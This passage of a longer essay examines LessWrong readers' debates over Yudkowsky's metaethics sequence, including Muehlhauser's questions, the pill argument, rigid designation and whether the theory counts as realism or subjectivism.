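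Yudkowsky said the closest view he had found in standard philosophy was "moral functionalism", or "analytical descriptivism". The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson developed it in the 1990s, partly with Philip Pettit. Functionalists define a thing by the part it plays. A bottle cap can serve as a bishop in chess if it starts on the right square and moves diagonally. Jackson likewise defines rightness as whatever property plays a certain part in people's moral thinking.

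To specify that part, Jackson starts with what ordinary people take for granted about morality. Some of these assumptions lead from plain facts to moral verdicts, for example that hurting people for fun is wrong. Some connect moral ideas, for example that if you have a right to something, others have a duty not to take it. Others connect moral judgement to action, since people who think they ought to help are usually inclined to. Jackson then imagines people improving these assumptions by reflection and debate until the assumptions stop changing. He replaces every moral word in the final version with a blank, and identifies rightness, goodness and so on with the properties that together fit all the blanks. He thinks we could in principle describe these properties without moral words.

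The comparison is a good one, because Jackson and Yudkowsky both treat moral statements as true or false without adding anything to the natural world. Both let refined opinion correct present opinion, and neither expects to write down the whole standard. Jackson could also agree with Yudkowsky that the Pebblesorters are concerned with something other than morality. The word "functionalism" may suggest that they have a morality too, because their standard moves them as ours moves us, but the role Jackson describes also includes verdicts about cruelty and promises, which a passion for prime heaps doesn't fit.

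Jackson's view shares a difficulty that readers had found in Yudkowsky's. Jackson hoped that people's moral opinions would converge after enough debate, but allowed that they might not, in which case moral words would mean different things in different communities. Muehlhauser was less hopeful about finding one shared meaning. In his later post *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, he listed common definitions of "morally good", ranging from whatever gives most people most pleasure to whatever accords with the divine will.

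### What Gary should do

Muehlhauser followed up with three questions about a man called Gary, writing "should_gary" for what Gary should do by Gary's own standard.

Muehlhauser first asked whether anything besides Gary's preferences could justify saying that Gary should_gary do something, and answered no himself. Yudkowsky called the question ill-formed. In his view, when Gary asks what is right, he is asking something like what would help people have more fun, not what would match the preferences in his brain. If Gary then asks what justifies this standard, he may be applying the standard to itself. In that case he will find it justified, because it does seem better to care about fairness than about one's own desires. Otherwise he must be imagining rightness as a separate ingredient that could be detached from happiness and attached to pain, which would make it good to do evil. Yudkowsky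 didn't believe in any such ingredient.

He had reason to avoid a plain yes or no, since "yes" might suggest the separate ingredient and "no" would turn Gary's preferences into his reason for saving a child. But Muehlhauser was asking a standard question. Philosophers mostly agree that a desire can justify an "ought". For example, if you want to catch the 8:15 train, you ought to leave now. They dispute whether anything else can, such as a divine command or the intrinsic value of a thing. Muehlhauser wanted to know why such things should count when facts about which arrangements of marbles look like Penélope Cruz from a distance do not. Yudkowsky's answer implies that Gary should count fairness, but its only explanation of why fairness counts and the marbles don't relies on the standard that already favors fairness.

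The second question was whether "Gary should_gary do X" means that Gary would do X if he were fully informed and had reached *reflective equilibrium*, in which his values, his moral arguments and his idea of what counts as a moral argument have all settled into agreement. Yudkowsky said that reflective equilibrium plays a part, because people regard some apparent changes in their preferences as the discovery of a mistake. But he said the standard itself is a large logical function that refers to things like fairness and beauty, and refers to Gary only because his welfare is one of the things he values.

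Nick Beckstead, then a graduate student in philosophy, had told Muehlhauser that Yudkowsky's views resembled those of Michael Smith, another Australian philosopher, but Muehlhauser couldn't see the resemblance. Smith held that an act is right if all fully rational people would want it done in the circumstances. Like Yudkowsky, he corrected people's present desires by asking what they would want after better reasoning. But he put those improved desires into the definition of "right", which Yudkowsky had refused to do in *Morality as Fixed Computation* and refused again in his answer to Muehlhauser.

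Smith's definition also requires all fully rational agents to want the same things. If a paperclip maximizer could be fully rational and still want only paperclips, very little would be right by that definition, and perhaps nothing. Yudkowsky thinks such a machine is possible and that its wishes have no effect on what is right, so Jackson's view matches his better than Smith's does.

Muehlhauser's last question was whether Yudkowsky simply thought nobody could define "should" concisely, as Larry D'Anna had understood him. Yudkowsky replied that one can say concisely what *sort* of thing the word stands for, but can't write out the function it stands for concisely. Every short definition leaves something out, so "should" always seems to mean more than the definition says. He thought this encouraged the false belief, which he associated with G. E. Moore, that "should" names an indefinable extra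 property. In 2012 he added that even a complete definition would leave people doubtful, because they can't read their own source code and wouldn't recognize the function as theirs.

That may well be why the question of what is good always feels open. But people would also doubt a wrong definition, so the explanation doesn't help anyone tell whether a proposed definition is correct.

To show what the function contains, Yudkowsky quoted a list by the American philosopher William Frankena that includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, "adventure and novelty" and a just distribution of goods and evils. Yudkowsky said that this standard is written down only in human brains but is about things like fairness, not about brains. The builders of a well-meaning AI would therefore have it copy the standard from human brains rather than type in the list themselves.

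### What the pill proves

Yudkowsky offered a proof that Gary isn't asking about his own preferences. Gary would refuse a pill that changed them, because taking it wouldn't change what is right.

The commenter wedrifid said that the pill didn't prove the conclusion, without necessarily rejecting the conclusion itself. Even if Gary really were asking what would match his brain's current preferences, he would refuse the pill, because those preferences are for things other than having new preferences. A woman who wants her orchard to outlive her won't take a drug that would make her stop caring about it, even if the drug would leave her with fewer unsatisfied desires.

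A commenter called Pfft suggested a stricter test, in which Gary could travel back in time and give himself the pill at the age of two, or would just be asked whether he now wishes his parents had done so. Presumably he would still say no. Wedrifid answered that this made no difference. If Gary wants X, Y and Z to happen, he wants them to happen whatever state his own atoms are in, now or at any other time, and giving the pill to his younger self would make them less likely.

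Wedrifid was right about the proof. Gary's refusal to take the pill counts against the view that the right thing is to satisfy whatever preferences people end up with. But if Gary now prefers fun and fairness, then "what Gary actually prefers now" and "fun and fairness" pick out the same outcomes, and no pill example can distinguish them. To show that Gary is thinking about fun and not about his preference for fun, Yudkowsky has to rely on the reasons people give for what they did. Those reasons are good evidence of what Gary has in mind, but they don't settle Chappell's further claim that Gary's desires explain why his word "right" stands for fun and fairness.

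Yudkowsky gave a better illustration in *By Which It May Be Judged*. An unexpectedly short or surprisingly general mathematical proof gives him a feeling of elegance. Suppose somebody rewired his brain so that he got the feeling from proofs whose words contain lots of vowels. Those proofs wouldn't become elegant, and his feeling would now be about vowels. He thought it would even feel different from inside, "vowelly" instead of elegant. He made a similar claim about people reprogrammed to count paperclips, and a commenter asked how he could know. The argument depends on whether there is something for the feeling to be right or wrong about, not on how the change would feel. Mathematicians can partly check judgments of elegance against formal measures of simplicity that don't refer to anyone's feelings, but nobody has a comparable check on the human moral standard.

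### Five points and five pebbles

Muehlhauser was still waiting for his "Aha!" moment. He listed five things that he thought he understood and asked Yudkowsky to confirm them.

His first point was that human values are complex, in that evolution and culture have left people wanting many things that no simple formula captures. His second was that people can change their metaethics without changing their everyday behavior, as he knew from having given up Christianity. His third and fourth restated earlier posts about words like "attractive" and about minds that have to judge their own reliability.

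Muehlhauser's fifth point was "Nothing is fundamentally moral", by which he meant that nothing would have value in a universe with nobody to value it.

Yudkowsky replied "1-4 yes", but called the fifth questionable. He asked what it would be like if something *were* fundamentally moral, and said that if Muehlhauser couldn't say, the phrase was "confused rather than untrue". In his view, people had been "looking in the wrong closet", rather than opening the closet of fundamental morality and finding it empty.

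He agreed that he was generally indifferent to what happens in a universe without observers, but he regarded this as a fact about his own values and not a truth of metaethics, "for indifference is also a value". A paperclip maximizer would care very much how many paperclips such a universe contained. He suspected Muehlhauser of looking for a theory in which objects "pick up a charge of value" when somebody values them. In Yudkowsky's view, things like life and consciousness make a moral difference, but the fact that a paperclip maximizer likes paperclips does not.

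Muehlhauser had a fair reply to the charge of confusion, which was that "fundamentally moral" was Yudkowsky's own phrase, from one of the posts in the sequence, and he hadn't known what it meant. He had translated it into the nearest terms he knew, J. L. Mackie's "intrinsic prescriptivity" and Christine Korsgaard's "intrinsic goodness". Korsgaard distinguishes how people value a thing from where its value comes from. Someone may treasure a photograph for its own sake, although its value comes from the person in it. A thing is intrinsically good in her sense only if it has its goodness in itself. Muehlhauser thought that nothing did, or that the idea was confused. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought that life and consciousness had this kind of value.

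Yudkowsky answered by asking whether a heap of five pebbles is intrinsically prime, or whether something outside the heap attaches a "PRIME" tag to it and could be made to attach the same tag to a heap of six. He doubted that the word "intrinsic" helped, since the physical universe contains no separate particles of primeness. But he said the awfulness of a murder is exactly as intrinsic as the primeness of the heap. Nobody could make the murder good by rewriting a stone tablet, just as nobody could make the heap composite without changing the number of pebbles. The Pebblesorters' lack of interest in murder doesn't make it less awful either.

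This answers Korsgaard's question reasonably well. Five pebbles are prime because of how many there are, and on Yudkowsky's account a murder is awful because of what happens to the victim, whatever anyone thinks of it. But Muehlhauser had also mentioned Mackie, who was asking about a value that would by itself demand action from anyone who knew of it. Primeness makes no such demand, and Yudkowsky said in the same reply that one could build a mind to care about prime heaps instead of morality. So Yudkowsky accepts something close to Korsgaard's intrinsic goodness and rejects Mackie's intrinsic prescriptivity. Muehlhauser had treated the two as nearly the same idea, and Yudkowsky didn't distinguish them in his reply.

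Yudkowsky added that murder wouldn't be good on "moral Twin Earth" either. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had imagined this planet, where people use moral words much as we do but apply them by a different standard. Horgan and Timmons thought we would see ourselves as disagreeing with those people about what is right. If the inhabitants' standard differs from ours, Yudkowsky has to treat their word "right" as he treated the Babyeaters' word, as a name for something else.

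### Two readers' summaries

Other readers also answered Muehlhauser, and some of their answers conflicted. Matt_Simpson told him that there is no single "should", only a separate one for each agent. According to each agent's "should", everybody ought to maximize that agent's preferences. On this reading, Yudkowsky's plain "should" means "should_human", and leaving off the subscript is "an error of terminology". Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had a name for something like this, the *prudential* ought, which is about what people should do to serve their own ends. Matt_Simpson accepted the description but warned that it didn't make selfishness permissible, since most people's ends include the good of others.

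Ata answered very differently when Muehlhauser proposed that values must derive from preferences and that he should do whatever would best fulfill his own preferences. Ata rejected both claims, arguing that other people's preferences matter morally but that preferences aren't the source of morality. People can expect to find information about morality only in human minds, but "morality is not defined by being found in human minds." If every agent should do whatever satisfies its own values, "should" would work like the calculator that is correct whatever it displays.

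Yudkowsky replied to ata's comment, "I endorse the above." His answers about Gary support the same reading. TheOtherDave had also warned that Yudkowsky was unlikely to agree with Matt_Simpson, because Yudkowsky wouldn't think paperclips had become right if aliens turned everybody into paperclip maximizers.

Matt_Simpson answered that "right_human" names one specific function, which aliens wouldn't change by changing human beings. So he and ata agreed about the aliens, and neither thought a paperclip maximizer would be moved by what is right. They disagreed about whether the maximizer *should* make paperclips. Matt_Simpson would say that it should by its own standard and shouldn't by ours. Ata and Yudkowsky would say that it shouldn't, and would use a word other than "should" for what meets its standard.

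Yudkowsky's wording partly supports Matt_Simpson on one point. In the exchange about Gary, Yudkowsky wrote of the large function that "any particular human refers to by 'should'", and he used "should_Gary" without complaint. This suggests that each person's "should" refers to that person's own function, even if the functions are very similar. It doesn't suggest that people should maximize their preferences, because Gary's function is about fun and fairness.

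TheOtherDave questioned whether anybody needed the word "right". People could instead say that they endorse what they value, find out in more detail what that is and build machines to bring it about. If people a thousand years from now want something different, they will believe that what they want is right, by the same mental steps that lead us to believe it of what we want. A reader called endoself replied that talk of "wanting" is risky too, because it can make its users sound like egoists, or like people who think it would be good to rewire everyone's brain for constant pleasure because the rewired people would want it to continue.

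### What Muehlhauser still did not see

After reading ata's summary, Muehlhauser still asked what morality could contain besides preferences. When someone told him that people care about other things too, not only each other's preferences, he answered, "it's still all preferences."

He was using "preference" for anything that people care about, and in that sense he was right. But when someone wants a quiet house, "preference" can mean either the wanting or the quiet itself. Yudkowsky's function lists things like the quiet, so he could agree that people prefer everything on the list and still deny that it is a list of preferences in the first sense. Ata told Muehlhauser that he was asking the wrong questions and recommended more posts from the sequence. Nobody who spoke for Yudkowsky explained, in the terms Muehlhauser had asked for, what makes fairness a source of "ought".

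Chappell's comment gave Muehlhauser a version of the theory he could follow, and he then tried to restate it without moral words. He suggested that people really care about things like peace, love and discovery, not whatever triggers reward signals in their brains. Otherwise they shouldn't mind if a superintelligent machine rewired them to get those signals only from sitting in a jar. So he had understood the point of Gary's pill. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov replied that forbidding the rewiring wouldn't be enough, because even an unmodified brain can give the wrong answer, just as a good calculator can.

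Muehlhauser had also been unsure what part reflective equilibrium played in the theory and had serious reservations about it as a method. In 2013 he was still unclear why Yudkowsky expected different people's values to converge.

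## The 2013 thread that asked why the sequence was not understood

In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, ChrisHallquist (2013) said the sequence had made perfect sense to him. He knew many readers felt otherwise, since even the site's wiki described it as an unsuccessful explanation of Yudkowsky's views. He was thinking of writing an explanation and wanted to know what to cover. He couldn't tell from the old comments what problem people had with the sequence, though there was a lot of arguing over whether Yudkowsky counted as a relativist.

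He gave two reasons why he might have had an easier time. He had already read *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's story about the Babyeaters. He also had a background in academic philosophy and had connected the theory with rigid designators independently of Chappell.

The post, dated 29 October, drew 231 comments, many of which offered an explanation of why the sequence was not understood. Readers' vote totals are some guide to which explanations people found helpful, though not to which were correct.

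### Two claims that seem to conflict

Ishaan's diagnosis got the most votes. Yudkowsky claims that morality isn't arbitrary, so people can make definite moral statements, and also that no argument would compel every possible mind. Ishaan thought readers were confused because they couldn't see how to hold both views. His solution was that Yudkowsky uses "good" to mean roughly what humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would favor. Love and pleasure are part of the definition of "good", just as paperclips are part of the definition of "paperclippy". A paperclip maximizer can agree that killing is immoral and still not mind it, as long as the killing is paperclippy.

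In a later comment Ishaan distinguished a shared sense of "good" from a personal one. In the shared sense, "good" refers to the human consensus, which Pebblesorters don't care about. In the personal sense, it refers to whatever an individual thinks everybody ought to promote, so Pebblesorters think that prime heaps are good. A Pebblesorter can even be selfish in this sense, by hoarding pebbles to build more heaps personally, or evil, by knowingly building heaps that aren't prime. Ishaan thought Yudkowsky used the shared sense while his confused readers used the personal one. The quarrel depended on what one meant by "good", much as the old quarrel about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it depends on what one means by "sound".

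This explains much of the argument about relativism, but Ishaan went too far in calling the confusion "entirely semantic". Chappell knew which sense Yudkowsky was using, but thought two people with different fundamental values could still disagree about abortion, with at least one of them mistaken, and neither of Ishaan's senses allows for that.

Eugine_Nier doubted there was anything to explain, because both of Yudkowsky's claims are also true of physics and nobody finds that confusing. Ishaan replied that rational agents ought to converge on the same physics. Eugine_Nier said this was only because people make it part of the definition of "rational agent". Ishaan didn't deny it, but saw little point in discussing agents with no grasp of evidence, since you can't argue with an object.

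Another commenter suggested a cruder difference between physics and morality. The commenter said that if two groups go to war over a disagreement about physics, whoever is closer to the truth will win, but if they go to war over morality, everybody ends up dead, having learned almost nothing.

TheAncientGeek had heard someone use *No Universally Compelling Arguments* as a decisive refutation of moral realism, and objected that no serious realist expects to persuade people who are insane or very unintelligent. Realists need only hold that "suitably motivated and equipped people" can discover moral truths independently, as they can in mathematics. ChrisHallquist defended the sequence with a similar comparison, asking why the lack of universally compelling arguments should threaten the objectivity of morality if it doesn't threaten that of mathematics.

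TheAncientGeek was right that realism survives the argument about possible minds, but the phrase "suitably motivated" raises a problem. To follow a proof about primes, a mathematician has to reason well and pay attention, but doesn't have to like primes. If moral inquirers must already care about people's lives and happiness, then realists have offered the Pebblesorters nothing that Yudkowsky hadn't. If they needn't care, realists have to explain how a species that has never met human beings would find the same moral truths. On Yudkowsky's theory, a Pebblesorter could work out what is right by studying people, but without people to study, it would have no reason to choose that standard over any other.

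### What the most popular answer left out

Tyrrell_McAllister pointed out that Ishaan's definition omits rigidity. If "good" just means what our extrapolated volition favors, someone will ask whether different things would be good if our extrapolated volition were different. Yudkowsky wants the answer to be no. Tyrrell_McAllister's improved definition was that "good" means roughly what is favored by our extrapolated volition as it actually is, in this world right now.

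In his 2008 post *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky had rejected a similar definition from Toby Ord. Ord's version refers to one person and Ishaan's to humanity, but both define a moral word in terms of improved human wishes. Five years later, the most popular explanation of the theory on LessWrong still contained an idea that Yudkowsky had written a post to correct.

Ishaan did say "roughly", and later added that extrapolated volition was only one way to make "good" precise. The comment also includes love and pleasure in the definition of "good", which is much closer to what Yudkowsky meant. It combines two definitions that usually give the same answer.

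TheAncientGeek asked whether Ishaan meant the extrapolated volition of each person or of humanity as a whole. Ishaan replied that the answer was ambiguous because Yudkowsky had been ambiguous.

Years later, a commenter called TAG added that Ishaan's account makes the theory look like an argument by definition, which is strange because Yudkowsky hates such arguments. TAG also said that the definition isn't even one that people already accept. The complaint is fair to Ishaan's summary but less fair to the sequence, in which Yudkowsky argues for his account of "right", a disputable step that the summary leaves out.

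### The cake

The commenter gjm thought that the arguments about definitions fully explained why the sequence was not understood. In gjm's reading, Yudkowsky insists that he isn't a relativist, but seems to define good and bad by what human beings actually value, and then to announce as an objective fact that misery is bad and fun is good. gjm said that to many people this sounds exactly like relativism with some word games added.

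Nshepperd replied that readers hear it this way because most of them don't have a good grasp of the difference between sense and reference. If humans valued only cake, one could define "good" as either "whatever humans value" or "cake". For now, someone looking for good things would come back with cake under either definition.

Suppose everybody wakes up tomorrow indifferent to cake and passionate about soup. If "good" means "whatever humans value", soup has become good and cake no longer is. If "good" means "cake", then cake is as good as ever and people have stopped caring about what is good. So "Cake is good regardless of what humans value" is false under the first definition and true under the second. Nshepperd argued that Yudkowsky's "good" works like the second, with happiness, fun and so on in place of cake.

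Gjm accepted nshepperd's correction, called the original comment "downright misleading", and blamed the temptation to be brief when typing on a tablet. In the stored copy of the thread, gjm's original comment has 17 points, the same as the correction.

Elsewhere in the thread, nshepperd gave a practical test for telling such definitions apart. If somebody tells you to sort pebbles into prime heaps, you start by calculating primes. If somebody tells you to do whatever Pebblesorters care about, you start by finding a Pebblesorter and questioning it. You may end up building the same heaps, but only the second instruction mentions Pebblesorters. Viliam_Bur made a similar comparison for humans. If you had the finished program of a friendly AI, you would only have to run it, but if you were told to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, you would have to question some humans.

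Nobody has that finished program, which makes "good" harder than "cake". People can recognize a cake without conducting a survey, but they can't list everything that is good. In practice, someone told to do what is good would start by examining human beings, including themselves, and so would someone told to do what humans would value on reflection. Another commenter, Jack, called nshepperd's account excellent but asked, "Why bother with the middle man?" He saw no reason to treat goodness as something separate from human values if nobody can define "good" and everyone keeps consulting those values to find out what it covers.

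Nshepperd answered that people who valued cake would want a word for it, to tell plans that lead to cake from plans that don't. They wouldn't have to believe in a perfect cake in some higher realm. Jack had no objection to using the word "good" in this way, so long as everyone understood that people created it and didn't discover it.

Another answer to Jack is that the instrument people consult need not be what they are trying to learn about. A doctor reads a thermometer to learn whether a child has a fever, but the fever isn't a fact about thermometers. The comparison supports Yudkowsky only up to a point, because the doctor can also feel the child's forehead, whereas people can use only human judgment to learn what is good.

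### Columns and sums

Shmi had read *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, a post in the sequence, many times and was still confused about the sense in which Yudkowsky thought morality was objective. Vaniver answered that the Parthenon has 46 outer columns and that 15 × 2 + 8 × 2 is 46. Anyone can check both facts, but only the first could have been different, because the Greeks could have built the temple with another number of columns. Vaniver thought that human morality was objective in the way the column count is, and that Yudkowsky seemed to imply, wrongly, that it was objective in the way the sum is.

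Nshepperd's cake example helps to explain why Yudkowsky would say this. Human beings came to value happiness and fun, but they might have evolved to value something else, so this fact is like the number of columns. The verdict that a given standard yields in a given situation is like the sum. Yudkowsky uses "right" to mean the standard itself, so he can say that the verdict couldn't have been different while admitting that people might never have cared about it.

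TheAncientGeek asked why it makes sense to wonder whether we value the right things, if good is just whatever we value. Nshepperd replied that a question can seem open even when only one answer is logically possible, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim connected with prime numbers that nobody had proved by 2013. TheOtherDave instead attributed the question to habit. People often ask whether something is good food, good wood for a house or a good exercise program, and these questions make sense because people want something from the food, the wood or the program. They then ask in the same form whether their values are good values. TheOtherDave thought this would feel like a real question whether or not it was one.

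TheAncientGeek objected that any bad theory can succeed if its defenders are allowed to dismiss whatever it can't explain. TheOtherDave replied that any theory can fail if its critics are allowed to demand explanations of things that don't exist. TheOtherDave admitted that the story about habit didn't prove that the question was empty, only that the feeling of a real question wasn't good evidence of one.

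### The ice cream

Rob Bensinger couldn't see why anyone found Ishaan's two claims hard to combine. He gave the example of his own preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate. The preference isn't arbitrary, because it has physical causes and he can't change it at will. Other people can study it and make true or false statements about it. Yet no argument would make every possible mind like vanilla. He thought Yudkowsky viewed ethics much as most people view matters of taste, as a body of facts that inevitably refer to the preferences in particular creatures' brains.

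The comparison shows that the two claims are compatible, but it is a poor guide to Yudkowsky's theory. In 2008 Yudkowsky used ice cream as an example of a personal preference, in contrast to morality. Also, Bensinger's facts about taste refer to brains, whereas Yudkowsky says that a murder is wrong because of things like what happens to the victim.

The commenter buybuydandavis liked the comparison with taste but couldn't tell from the sequence whether Yudkowsky was a "subjectivist" or a "universalist". Bensinger suggested comparing morality to liking ice cream in general, since nearly everybody likes it. Jack pointed out that the two labels aren't opposites. If morality were whatever the law requires, it would vary from country to country but wouldn't be subjective in Jack's sense. If it consisted of attitudes that everyone shared, it would be both subjective and universal, so Bensinger's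 comparison makes morality less variable without making it less subjective.

### Jack's complaint about the name

Jack said he understood the theory, if Chappell's reading was accurate, and was puzzled only by "everyone's insistence on calling it a moral realist view". According to Jack, nearly everyone on the site agreed about the facts. An animal on Earth has partly ordered preferences about how the world should be and how similar animals should act. Evolution and culture gave it these preferences, and its English-speaking members describe them with words like "right" and "wrong". Jack thought this was plainly subjectivism. He suggested that LessWrong's readers might dislike the names for any kind of anti-realism because they had argued with so many religious believers or become so annoyed with relativists.

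Jack had considered rigidity and thought it explains why people who imagine wanting to murder children don't conclude that murdering them would then be moral. But Jack thought it also obscures where moral beliefs come from, because human attitudes determine which facts we group under the word "right".

ChrisHallquist replied that Jack had misdescribed Yudkowsky's view. Sentences about water are not about English speakers, even though English speakers determine what the word "water" means. Jack answered that the original comment had already allowed for this. Some mathematical function describes everything that ChrisHallquist finds funny, just as some function describes the behavior of atoms. Jack argued that if having such a function is enough to make morality objective, it makes every concept objective.

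ChrisHallquist was right about what moral sentences are about, and Jack was right that this isn't "realism" in the strict sense. Even humor seems to pass Yudkowsky's pill test. Suppose a drug made everyone laugh at the telephone directory. Many people would say that the directory was no funnier than before and that the drug had damaged everyone's sense of humor, but few of them would conclude that jokes are funny independently of human beings. So holding a word's meaning fixed while imagining changed attitudes doesn't show that what the word refers to is independent of people in every way that matters to a realist.

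Carinthium objected to Jack's view on the grounds that most people in history have believed that right and wrong are objective. Carinthium argued that a Stone Age man debating morals wasn't thinking about attitudes at any level of his brain, so he couldn't have been referring to them. Jack replied that if people really were referring to something objective, and it doesn't exist, then all their moral statements are false or meaningless. Jack preferred a more charitable reading, but Carinthium thought the evidence about people's beliefs was too clear for charity. Jack eventually suggested that subjectivism and the view that all moral statements are false were two ways of describing the same situation.

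Carinthium's Stone Age man could also support Yudkowsky. If somebody has stolen his spear, he is probably thinking about the spear and the thief, not about attitudes. He needn't be thinking about a mysterious objective property either.

### Realist, cognitivist or subjectivist?

Jack had a longer argument with Douglas_Knight, who said that Yudkowsky loudly denies being a relativist but is much less vocal about being a realist. According to Douglas_Knight, Yudkowsky will say he is a realist if asked, but will call himself a "cognitivist" if asked to describe himself. Douglas_Knight at first took "cognitivist" to suggest that Yudkowsky was an anti-realist. Gjm thought this was backwards, because rejecting cognitivism is one of the main ways to reject realism.

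Jack then set out the standard classification, which looks roughly like this:

| View | Can moral statements be true or false? | What are they supposed to be about? | Are any of them true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivism | No | Nothing; they express feelings, like booing | No |
| Error theory | Yes | Facts that don't depend on minds | No |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Facts that depend on minds | Yes |
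| Realism | Yes | Facts that don't depend on minds | Yes |

All realists are therefore cognitivists, but not all cognitivists are realists. Jack cited Wikipedia, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the first point. Douglas_Knight accepted that cognitivists could be realists, but explained that the label "cognitivist" gives the wrong impression. People usually sort moral theories into realist and anti-realist first, so someone who bothers to mention cognitivism sounds like an anti-realist.

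Douglas_Knight mainly argued that philosophers use these words less consistently than Jack thought. Jack had said that realism excludes subjectivism by definition. But according to the Stanford entry on anti-realism, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who wrote the same encyclopedia's entry on realism, counts subjectivism as a kind of realism. Jack replied that Sayre-McCord's position is unusual, but that he starts from the standard definitions and argues for a different arrangement. Jack said anyone could work out Sayre-McCord's view from a one-paragraph summary. He wanted the same from people who described Yudkowsky's view, and made fun of "subjectively objective" as an oxymoron that replaced perfectly good existing terms.

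Douglas_Knight answered that Yudkowsky had spelled out his view in tens of thousands of words, and that standard jargon would confuse ordinary readers for the benefit of philosophers, who wouldn't understand either. Jack said that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody currently understood Yudkowsky's view, and that reading a couple of encyclopedia articles wasn't much to ask. TheAncientGeek agreed with Jack in wanting a summary in standard terms, after failing to find a single coherent theory in Yudkowsky's posts.

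Yudkowsky's reason for preferring "cognitivist", as he had explained in 2010, was that "realist" can also suggest a belief in some mysterious moral substance.

The standard classification also divides theories by whether they make moral facts depend on minds, and his theory can be placed on either side. Like a realist, he denies that murder would become acceptable if everybody wanted to murder. But he also holds that human minds help to explain why the word "wrong" refers to what it does, which Jack regards as subjectivism. Buybuydandavis gave an example of how unclear the phrase "depends on minds" can be. Suppose you think it is fine to eat cows, but would change your mind if you knew more and thought for longer. If it is wrong for you to eat cows, it is unclear whether that depends on your mind, because your present opinion doesn't make it wrong but the opinion you would reach might.

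So no single label would have described the theory accurately. Jack's request was still reasonable, because Yudkowsky could have used the ordinary terms and added a sentence or two on where his theory differs from them.

### Human morality and everyone else's

Komponisto's diagnosis was a reply to Muehlhauser, who had complained in the thread that Yudkowsky never argued for the convergence of values he seemed to expect. Komponisto thought that the sequence, despite its name, was mostly not about metaethics. He wrote morality[X] for the morality of a group X, and CEV[X] for the group's coherent extrapolated volition. The claim that he thought Yudkowsky argued for was about one species:

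morality[humans] = CEV[humans]

He thought the sequence only implied a more general claim and never argued for it:

for all X, morality[X] = CEV[X]

If X stands for the Pebblesorters, the general claim is that their morality is whatever they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, presumably prime heaps. Komponisto regarded the human claim as ethics, because it identifies the standard that humans have. The general claim is metaethics because it explains what makes something a morality for anyone.

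He also complained that Yudkowsky spent much of his effort attacking two conclusions that people might wrongly draw from the human claim, and he thought both attacks were beside the point. One conclusion is that every other species has the same morality as humans, or morality[X] = CEV[humans] for all X. TheOtherDave thought Yudkowsky attacked this because some people expect a superintelligent machine to work out how to behave ethically and then do it. The other is that if somebody gave humans different values tomorrow, this would change what we mean by "morality" today. Komponisto wrote this as CEV["humans"] and said *No License To Be Human* was directed against it.

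Douglas_Knight asked what metaethics was for, if not to point people to an ethical theory. Komponisto replied that metaethics is about what it would mean for an ethical theory to be correct and how we could know. Komponisto also thought a series should be named after its conclusion, so someone who derived a theory of physics from a theory of art history should call the result physics. Douglas_Knight thought metaethics covered whatever questions must come before ethics, and that Yudkowsky's posts dealt only with those.

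TheOtherDave doubted that Yudkowsky accepted even the human claim as an exact equation. Yudkowsky might regard extrapolated volition only as the best practical approximation to morality anyone had found. Similarly, someone may think that freezing a brain preserves more information than burying it, without thinking that freezing reliably works. Komponisto said he hadn't meant to draw such a fine distinction.

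The charge is only partly fair. The sequence says far more about human morality than about moralities in general, but Yudkowsky's argument in *Could Anything Be Right?* isn't restricted to humans, which gives some support to the general claim. If a person who has no idea what is right or how to find out has left the word "right" without a meaning, the same should apply to a Pebblesorter who has no idea which heaps are correct or how to find out, and to its word for correct heaps.

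But Yudkowsky wouldn't state the general claim in komponisto's notation, because he doesn't think Pebblesorters have a morality. By writing morality[Pebblesorters], komponisto already assumes that "morality" names a role that different standards can fill.

The notation is also ambiguous. Morality[X] could mean the standard that would move X after reflection, which Yudkowsky denies is the human standard for every species. It could also mean the standard for what X *should* do, which he accepts is the human one, because he thinks that even a Pebblesorter should save a drowning child, although it wouldn't care. Two readers could therefore agree about what Yudkowsky believes but disagree about whether he accepts komponisto's formula.

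### Who had understood it?

One commenter ran a poll asking whether people had understood the sequence when they read it. ChrisHallquist had expected many more people to say they hadn't. He wondered whether the complaints came from a loud minority, or whether people who had understood the sequence were more likely to vote.

Shmi asked how anybody would know whether they had understood the sequence, and whether there was a set of problems to test them. Shmi's comment got more votes than any diagnosis except Ishaan's and Muehlhauser's. Moss_Piglet pointed out that people who misunderstand something are often unaware of it. TheAncientGeek thought the real test was being able to explain a thing, and said several people had tried to explain the theory and given up in confusion.

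The thread gave mixed support to ChrisHallquist's guess that a philosophical background had helped him. Larks, who had studied academic philosophy, found the theory much clearer after recognizing it as rigid designation, although Yudkowsky's later misuse of the term hadn't helped. But TsviBT, who had never heard of rigid designators, thought the sequence made perfect sense. Manfred hadn't understood it at first reading, probably because he had not yet absorbed *A Human's Guide to Words*, an earlier series by Yudkowsky that uses much the same method.

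Some readers had trouble for other reasons. Timtyler remembered the sequence as long, rambling and full of special pleading, and questioned whether it made sense at all. ChrisHallquist asked which premises timtyler didn't share, but got no reply. When Carinthium asked about timtyler's own ethical views, timtyler mentioned disagreeing with Yudkowsky about evolution and utilitarianism, but didn't mention disagreeing with any step in the argument about the word "right".

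Byrnema, who had asked about "human-right" in 2010, said she hadn't reacted to some of Yudkowsky's examples as he seemed to expect. In *The Moral Void*, he asks whether you would kill babies if it were inherently the right thing to do. Byrnema's immediate answer was that killing them would then be right. She felt that her morality *did* change when she imagined different circumstances. ChrisHallquist asked whether she was imagining anything coherent, or only putting words together as one might say "p and not p". She gave two examples, babies who were going to suffer and baby mosquitoes that carried malaria.

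Those examples don't show her standard changing, because someone who would kill to prevent suffering or disease is applying the same values to different facts. Yudkowsky's pill leaves the facts about the victims alone and changes only what people want. But byrnema also said she could imagine feeling about human babies the way she felt about the mosquitoes. She was fairly sure that without an objective morality she had no terminal values, because everything depended on context. Yudkowsky's argument relies on readers being sure that the pill wouldn't make killing right. If byrnema wasn't sure of that, a better explanation of rigid designators would not have persuaded her.

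## The objection that shared human values were assumed and not argued for

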